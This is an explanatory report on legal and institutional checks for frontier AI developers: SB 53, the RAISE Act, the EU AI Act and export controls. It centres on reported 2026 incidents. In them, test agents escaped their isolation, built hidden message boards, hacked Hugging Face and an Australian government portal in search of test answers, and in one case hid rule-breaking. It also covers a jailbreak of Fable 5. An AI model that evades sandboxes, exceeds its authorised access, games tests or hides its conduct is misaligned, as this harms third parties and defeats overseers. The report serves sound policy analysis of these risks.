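# Institutional safeguards for AI developers: government restriction, peer review, whistleblowing, liability and senior management duties

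## What are these safeguards, and why might developers need them?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines them as models that could have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes "could" because developers would have to take many of the paper's proposed precautions before anyone knows what a given model can do.

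These safeguards concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm. California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

A developer trains and tests a model, and then may release it to the public. Before release, or sometimes instead of it, the developer uses the model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and a rule that takes effect at release does not cover it.

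Developers already use technical measures to keep models safe, such as isolating them from the internet or monitoring what they do. Institutional safeguards target the people who decide whether to use those measures and how much to spend on them. There are five main kinds.

- Government restriction is the power to forbid, delay, limit or withdraw a model, and a government could use it at any stage, through a licence to release or, more drastically, a licence to train.
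- Peer review brings in other developers, or a body the industry runs, to find dangers that a company has missed in its own model, usually between training and release.
- Whistleblowing carries a warning from an employee to someone with the power to act, and it can work earliest of all, because staff see a model take shape during training.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm it has caused, so the court acts last, and any prevention comes from the developer's expectation, back in training and testing, that it will have to pay.
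- Duties on directors and senior managers put a named person's own money or career at stake if that person fails to take reasonable care, and they can cover every decision from starting a training run to releasing the model.

A disclosure law resembles government restriction in that it makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but it leaves the choice of precautions largely to them. A third-party audit is similar to peer review, except that the inspector is neither the developer nor a competitor.

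### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case for judging all five safeguards occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own by operating software.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than the models it sells. It had set up the agents to work separately and without internet access. Without a human directing the individual steps, they got round both limits, exchanged messages through an internal software service, and entered outside systems, largely in search of answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model that the company did not intend to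 release. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. California's Attorney General later alleged that about 700 of them took part in the attack itself, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. A team inside OpenAI noticed both in late May. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the service they were using, OpenAI's security staff opened an incident, closed the gaps they could see, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know that the agents had an improvised message board, or what the traffic among them meant. By 8 July the agents had built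 another message board. The intrusion into Hugging Face began within days and lasted about two and a half days.

The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported in July that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and that it then notified Hugging Face and disclosed its part on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, gives a different order of events that is hard to reconcile with this account. It says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Even by OpenAI's account, the alert came from suspicious activity in its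 own network, about six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, for which OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore does not cover May. In September, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly gave its own assessment. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws the mundane immediate lesson that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel is more worried that current training methods can produce agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, break safety rules they have understood, and hide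 that they have done so.

The damage was small, far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets. The case is useful because it happened during training and testing, before a safeguard that started at public release would have applied. Such a safeguard would never have covered the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

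### Why developers may take too little care

Most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. Economists call this a negative externality, and they usually predict that a company will spend less on preventing such harm than the harm would justify. The summer's events fit this pattern on a small scale. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Each presumably had to find out, at its own expense, what had happened and whether it mattered. A central argument in California's complaint is that businesses and public bodies should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments.

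Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes would close that gap only up to a limit, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $200 million in delay and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. It saves society $1 billion on average, so it is well worth taking. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose only that much, so the precaution saves it only $100 million on average, half of what it costs. A developer that considers only its own interest will therefore not take the precaution. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. This reason for safeguards does not apply to an accident on the scale of July's, which a large developer could pay for many times over. It applies when the damages exceed what the company is worth, and care matters most in those cases.

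Developers also know more about their models than outsiders do. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, as Anderljung and colleagues stressed, and at that stage nobody outside the company has the model. Outsiders also lack a reliable count of what has gone wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by November, while telling state investigators that there had been more than 80. The state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations, and a loss-of-control incident is not necessarily a successful attack. OpenAI describes its effort since July as extensive and transparent. But both counts come from OpenAI, and the state has no independent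 way to check them.

After the events of May, some people inside OpenAI had the relevant knowledge, but it had not reached those who needed it. If a regulator had questioned the company's security leaders in June, they might well have given an honest but wrong answer. So a check on a developer has to catch concealment and also reach engineers like those who saw the odd traffic.

The remaining reason is competition. A developer that stops to make a model safer gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, and if they carry on, the pause may do the world little good. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that a company can slow its own pace but not its rivals', and cites the companies' own leaders as evidence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier capabilities. Sam Altman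 of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction. Amodei added that democracies feel a need to keep their lead over China, which limits how far they can slow down. These statements may deserve a slight discount, since a chief executive gives up nothing by saying that he would slow down if the others did. The companies' spending commitments are harder to discount. The paper cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale needs revenue soon, whatever its leaders think about pace.

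Developers may need these safeguards even if no one is reckless. Anderljung and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, concluded in 2023 that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

### Voluntary restraint in 2026

By December 2025, twelve companies had voluntarily published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes their contents. Nine of the policies contained conditions under which the company would halt plans to deploy a model. Eight contained conditions for halting development, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then in version 2.2.

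Two months later Anthropic rewrote that policy. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change comes close to admitting in writing that competition determines how much a developer loses by being cautious. It is also rather candid, since a company that privately meant to keep racing could have left the old promise in place and found a reason not to honour it.

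Over the summer, however, a voluntary rule that applied before release seems to have had some effect. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's own safety policy. That policy requires safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

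A second pause followed when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of agents to try to break out of its test environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training on 1 October. In the same weeks, it dropped the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and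 paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations.

These steps required sacrifices from the companies, and the September pause was clearly useful. It is less clear whether companies would do the same in ordinary times, since most of the steps came after something had already gone wrong. The companies chose when to stop and when to start again, and nobody outside had the authority to say that 11 days was too short. METR and Redwood Research, which had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, said in October that they had not verified the company's repairs. California also alleges that the training run of 20 September continued for another two hours after OpenAI's monitors had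 flagged it, because nothing stopped it automatically. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for voluntary restraint because it was based on a test result and came before any public harm, though it also came at the end of a very bad summer for the company.

The February rewrite and the later pauses are compatible, because a company can withdraw a promise to stop and still stop when it is alarmed. But without the promise, rivals, employees and the public can no longer count on it to stop, and a rival's caution depends partly on what it expects other companies to do.

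### The view that existing incentives suffice

Some people doubt that developers need further checks. They argue that a company that causes a disaster will lose its reputation and customers and face lawsuits under existing laws, and that new rules would add delay and favour companies that can afford the paperwork. Even Anderljung and colleagues, who want regulation, warn that too much of it could stifle innovation.

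*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) recounts a related argument from OpenAI's leaders. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the future will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI and society builds resilience to disruption. They compared this to the history of the car, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. The comparison supports broad access, but it is weaker support for the idea that companies need no outside compulsion, because two of the examples depend on governments enforcing rules.

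States and a private group are already using existing law to challenge OpenAI. Fifteen states demanded answers from the company in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and a public interest law group sued it in September (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's suit relies on public nuisance and a general statute on unfair competition, neither of which was written for AI. The civil penalties look small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations very differently, however, and the state is also seeking any profits from unlawful conduct and court-ordered changes to how OpenAI operates, which could matter far more.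 OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If OpenAI is right, a suit against one company is a poor remedy, and the case for rules that bind all major laboratories is stronger.

The argument is probably weakest where it relies on customers. OpenAI says the July events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. The events harmed third parties, who cannot respond by cancelling a subscription.

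The strongest evidence for deciding between these views would be a costly pause by a developer that had no recent incident and faced no questions from an attorney general. The pauses of August and September cannot show whether reputation, fear of the courts or real concern caused them, because all three were present. If competition makes developers less careful, those with a comfortable lead should hold back more often than those who are behind, as Anthropic's revised policy would suggest. It would also help to know how incidents come to light. Outside inspection would add a good deal if victims and subpoenas keep revealing cases that companies had not published, but less if developers find and report most incidents before the victims do. The California suit is a fair test of existing law, provided that a court rules in time to change how OpenAI tests its next models.

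## What must a developer disclose and report by law?

The United States has no federal law specifically for frontier developers. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone. General rules apply only if the behaviour also exposes personal data, matters to investors, harms consumers or falls under industry-specific rules. California, New York and Illinois have partly filled this gap with disclosure laws, and a broader European Union law includes similar duties.

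Under a disclosure law, a developer writes and publishes its own safety plan and is then legally required to follow it. The developer must also report incidents to a government office, which can compare what happened with the plan. The government can fine a developer that breaks its plan, hides an incident or lies about its precautions.

Under this approach, the state lets a company choose its own precautions, because the company has most of the expertise, but keeps the means to check on it. Officials only have to judge whether the company did what it said it would do, so legislators do not need to know how to make a frontier model safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, called this "trust but verify".

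### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

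Under the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with few sales could train a frontier model and stay in the lighter tier. According to Inside Global Tech (2025), the California report had cautioned against thresholds based on features of the developer, such as its number of employees, because they can miss important companies. The laboratory would still have to publish basic facts about each model it releases, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the act's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties might face at most a lawsuit under a more general law.

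A large developer's plan, which the act calls a frontier AI framework, must cover ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous, the precautions it takes at those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, and how it protects model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The company must also explain how it reviews its precautions before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model in internal use evades human oversight. The other subjects are technical standards, updates to the plan, the response to serious incidents, and the internal management that ensures the company carries out these processes.

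The act requires the company to describe its approach to each of these subjects and to follow that description, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. The company must review the plan at least once a year. It can change the plan at any time, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. So SB 53 would allow a developer to drop a promise as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it did so openly.

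When a large developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model that stays inside the company. But every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

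The word "any" matters because, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a company has a reason to assess less if it must report only when it assesses a risk and no rule says how thorough the assessment must be. SB 53 limits the problem somewhat by requiring the company to say in its plan how it assesses internal use and to follow that plan, but the company decides how much to promise in it.

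A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, counted from the day it discovers the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
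- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

The report needs only the date, a plain statement of what happened, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers from early 2026, noted that the state had not yet released its official reporting system. It also advised companies to decide what "discover" means, because the reporting deadline runs from discovery and the act does not define the word.

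A large developer that breaks its own plan, fails to publish or report, or makes a materially false statement risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Late amendments cut the cap from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm, and made the internal-use assessments confidential, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that legislators received shortly before the final vote.

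### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

The narrower definition excluded an important case, the attack on Hugging Face, seven months after SB 53 took effect. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Three of the four definitions plainly did not fit, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. In July, Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the fourth, deception of the developer, applied. The agents had got round the limits of OpenAI's test and tried to pass it with stolen answers, which could be deception. They could also have been using every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure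 hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the incident fell so far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

They also object more broadly that a developer often cannot know whether a model deceived it, or whether an event points to greater danger, until someone has investigated, so a law should not wait for those answers before requiring a report. The timing of Snow's statement supports this objection. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their detailed reports, so the state may have ruled the incident out with much less information than it later had.

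*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted the original draft. A much smaller change than SB 1047 would have covered this case. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers should have to report loss of control and model theft even when they do no harm, as well as events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures. An SB 53 report takes only a few lines, so the extra burden would be light.

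### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles California's SB 53, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and their plans will have to be more detailed. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, and the law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois' SB 315 also follows California's law but adds outside audits. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so New York's shorter deadline would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable.

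The EU's AI Act covers smaller models than California's law and imposes more duties. It treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm, if training it took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European AI Office can waive this classification. Otherwise, the developer has to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

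The EU set out the details of the Act's requirements in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security, but Meta has not. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that a company outside the Code must show that it meets the Act's requirements by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information. The Code covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also sets some minimum requirements that SB 53 lacks. For example, companies must protect their models at least against insiders and non-state outside attackers, and the Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider.

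A signatory reports a serious incident to the European AI Office within:

- two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days, for a death;
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It has to explain the root cause, the chain of events and what it has done or recommends to put things right. These details would answer many of the questions a California report leaves open, such as how the agents escaped and whether there had been earlier warnings.

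Signatories were supposed to follow the Code from August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to fine companies over these duties only since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, and California would need to prove 600 separate violations to reach the same sum.

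No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws by early December 2026. That means little so far in Europe, where four months is a short time for an investigation, or in New York, where the law has yet to take effect. California has had longer. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of launching its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping to its own safety commitments. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws. He may have thought them stronger, or found that SB 53 did not cover most of what he objected to.

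### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. It had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried to obtain non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal that Services Australia, a government agency, runs for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

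Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath of the intrusion using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that an Australian minister released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of old test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion and 29 days after OpenAI had the incident on record.

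The agency then caused a further delay. Its staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the flaw on 19 September.

The table shows when a report would have been due if each law had applied, counting from 12 August.

| Law | Did it require a report? | Deadline | Recipient |
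|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly not. Nobody was hurt, and the agent defeated Australia's controls, apparently without deceiving OpenAI. | 27 August | California Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | No. It was not yet in force, and it defines incidents as SB 53 does. | 15 August | New York State |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Doubtful, for the reasons below. | 17 August | European AI Office |

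Illinois' law would not have helped, since it uses the same definition of an incident. American data-breach laws protect personal information, and the agent seems to have taken none.

The European rules come closest to requiring a report of the Australian incident, in which an AI agent broke into a government server. The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but Australian officials rated the impact "low", so it is debatable whether this breach was serious. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. The agent ran on an unreleased model, so OpenAI would have had a good argument that the duty did not apply.

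Even a law that did apply would not have sent the report directly to Australia. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies, and with the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments or the victims of an incident. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act permits the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so the EU might have informed Australia if the two had such an agreement.

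These laws are meant to inform governments about catastrophic risk, but Services Australia needed a prompt warning that its server had a vulnerability, which a human attacker could have used at any time until 15 September. A duty to warn a system's owner once a model has broken in would have been far more useful here than any of the deadlines in the table. It would also be easy to apply, because the developer would not have to decide whether the event was catastrophic or deceptive.

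Neither kind of duty would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, since every deadline starts when the company finds out. A developer that monitors its tests poorly discovers less and so has less to report. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but proposed changes to it in August, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. One change would address this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could defeat a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI made this proposal during the weeks when it knew about the Medicare intrusion and had not told Australia.

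OpenAI has since changed its practice. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* describes a reporting framework that the company published on 16 September. Cases involving third parties go on a "Slow Track", with a first public notice as soon as possible. The six incident reports that came with the framework did not include the Medicare intrusion. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that he promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and said OpenAI would support mandatory breach reporting. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

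### Is disclosure worth having?

Critics of disclosure laws complain that a developer can write itself an easy plan. SB 53 may even encourage this, because a company that promises less is less likely to violate its plan, and a cautious lawyer will prefer "we consider" to "we will". This could be tested against METR's survey of December 2025, which recorded how many published policies contained conditions for halting deployment just before the law took effect. If that number falls, or the conditions become vaguer, the law is probably making companies promise less. Still, publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its words, as the Midas Project did. A watchdog cannot take the comparison to court, though, so enforcement depends largely on whether the Attorney General wants to pursue it.

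The fines are an even weaker point. For the smallest company in California's upper tier, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. A company that expected an honest report to delay a major release would save money by staying silent and paying the fine. It might still report because it feared damage to its reputation or what a later investigation would find, but the fine would have little influence on that decision. Europe's penalties are large enough to change that calculation if the Commission uses them.

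According to Inside Global Tech, the California report warned that a reporting system needs a clear definition of an adverse event and enough government resources to monitor the reports. The state has had trouble with both. An emergency office does not normally employ people who can judge whether a model has deceived its developer, and the Australian inbox shows that a correct warning can go unread when an agency does not expect it. California does seem to be recruiting, though. Michael Chen, who helped write a recent report on how to implement SB 53, now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

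That report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, contains the fullest defence of the approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that governments can use to write better rules. The report treats the law as insufficient on its own and recommends that California build up independent evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. After doing their work on the report, one of its writers joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI.

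The argument about premature rules is sound for technical precautions. Detailed test procedures written into law in 2025 would probably have focused on public release, whereas the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. But SB 53 did contain one detailed prediction, its list of incidents worth reporting, which failed its first major test. The legislature also made the list hard to correct. The Office of Emergency Services can accept equivalent federal rules in place of the state's, but the act gives it no general power to redefine an incident. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency that power, within narrow limits. Anyone who thinks AI rules go out of date quickly has good reason to agree.

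The claim that disclosure produces evidence has less support so far. Most of what the public knows about the summer's incidents came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary reports, outside researchers and the Attorney General's investigation, and SB 53 required none of these disclosures. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary contains only a handful of cases from the whole industry, far fewer than California says OpenAI alone has disclosed to its investigators, the definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of the evidence the law was supposed to collect.

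## Can a government stop a dangerous model, and when should it?

A disclosure law lets a developer release any model as long as it is open about the risks, while a power of restriction lets the government block a release. The forms of restriction differ mainly in who has to prove what, and when. While there is doubt about a model's safety, it stays unreleased if the developer must show that it is safe, but can be released if the government must show that it is dangerous.

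- A licence to train makes a developer satisfy a regulator before the model exists, so the evidence can only concern its security, its plans for testing and its earlier models. Anderljung and colleagues treated this in 2023 as a possible addition to licensing deployment.
- Approval before release makes the developer show that a finished model meets a standard.
- A mandatory test without a veto makes the developer hand over the model and wait, but the developer doesn't have to pass. OpenAI proposed this in June 2026, as Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, would evaluate each frontier model. The developer could then release it whatever the result, or if CAISI missed its deadline.
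- A court order puts the burden on the government, which has to persuade a judge that the danger is imminent.
- Withdrawal after release usually puts the burden on the government too, but by then customers depend on the model and someone may already have misused it. It achieves little against a model whose weights anyone can download.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can fine a developer that ignores either request. The developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. So the Commission needs good evidence, but it does not have to convince a judge beforehand that a disaster is near.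 Its power covers only the European market, so a withdrawn model could still be sold in the United States and used inside the company that made it.

### The Fable 5 case

The United States had no such law in June 2026, so the government used export controls. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

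At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, and this included its own foreign employees in the United States. The department threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

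Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published later, reports that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

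Officials disputed this account. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and lost the company the government's trust. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. A third explanation is that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim comes from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised it with the company.

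Anthropic's version is the most detailed, and outsiders could repeat its comparison with other models. But the company had an obvious interest in the result. Its version is hard to weigh against the government's because the government published neither the order nor the reasons for it. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June.

The legal basis was weak. Commerce cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner has no precedent. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is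 Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or source code. Kessler's bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model reveals some of its technology, because a foreign company can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The rules also weaken this reply, since they do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have little reason to decide the question.

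Export law also explains why the restriction was so blunt. The law applies to foreigners, and Commerce got a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign. A company able to verify nationality could have kept selling the same model to Americans, however dangerous it was.

On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power for testing them.

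Customers lost the models for almost three weeks and got back a slightly less useful Fable. Companies that had built Fable into their own software had to find a substitute, even if all their staff were American. Critics argued that the shutdown gave Chinese developers valuable time (NDTV Profit, 2026). Three weeks is not much time to catch up, but the argument would be stronger if such interruptions became common.

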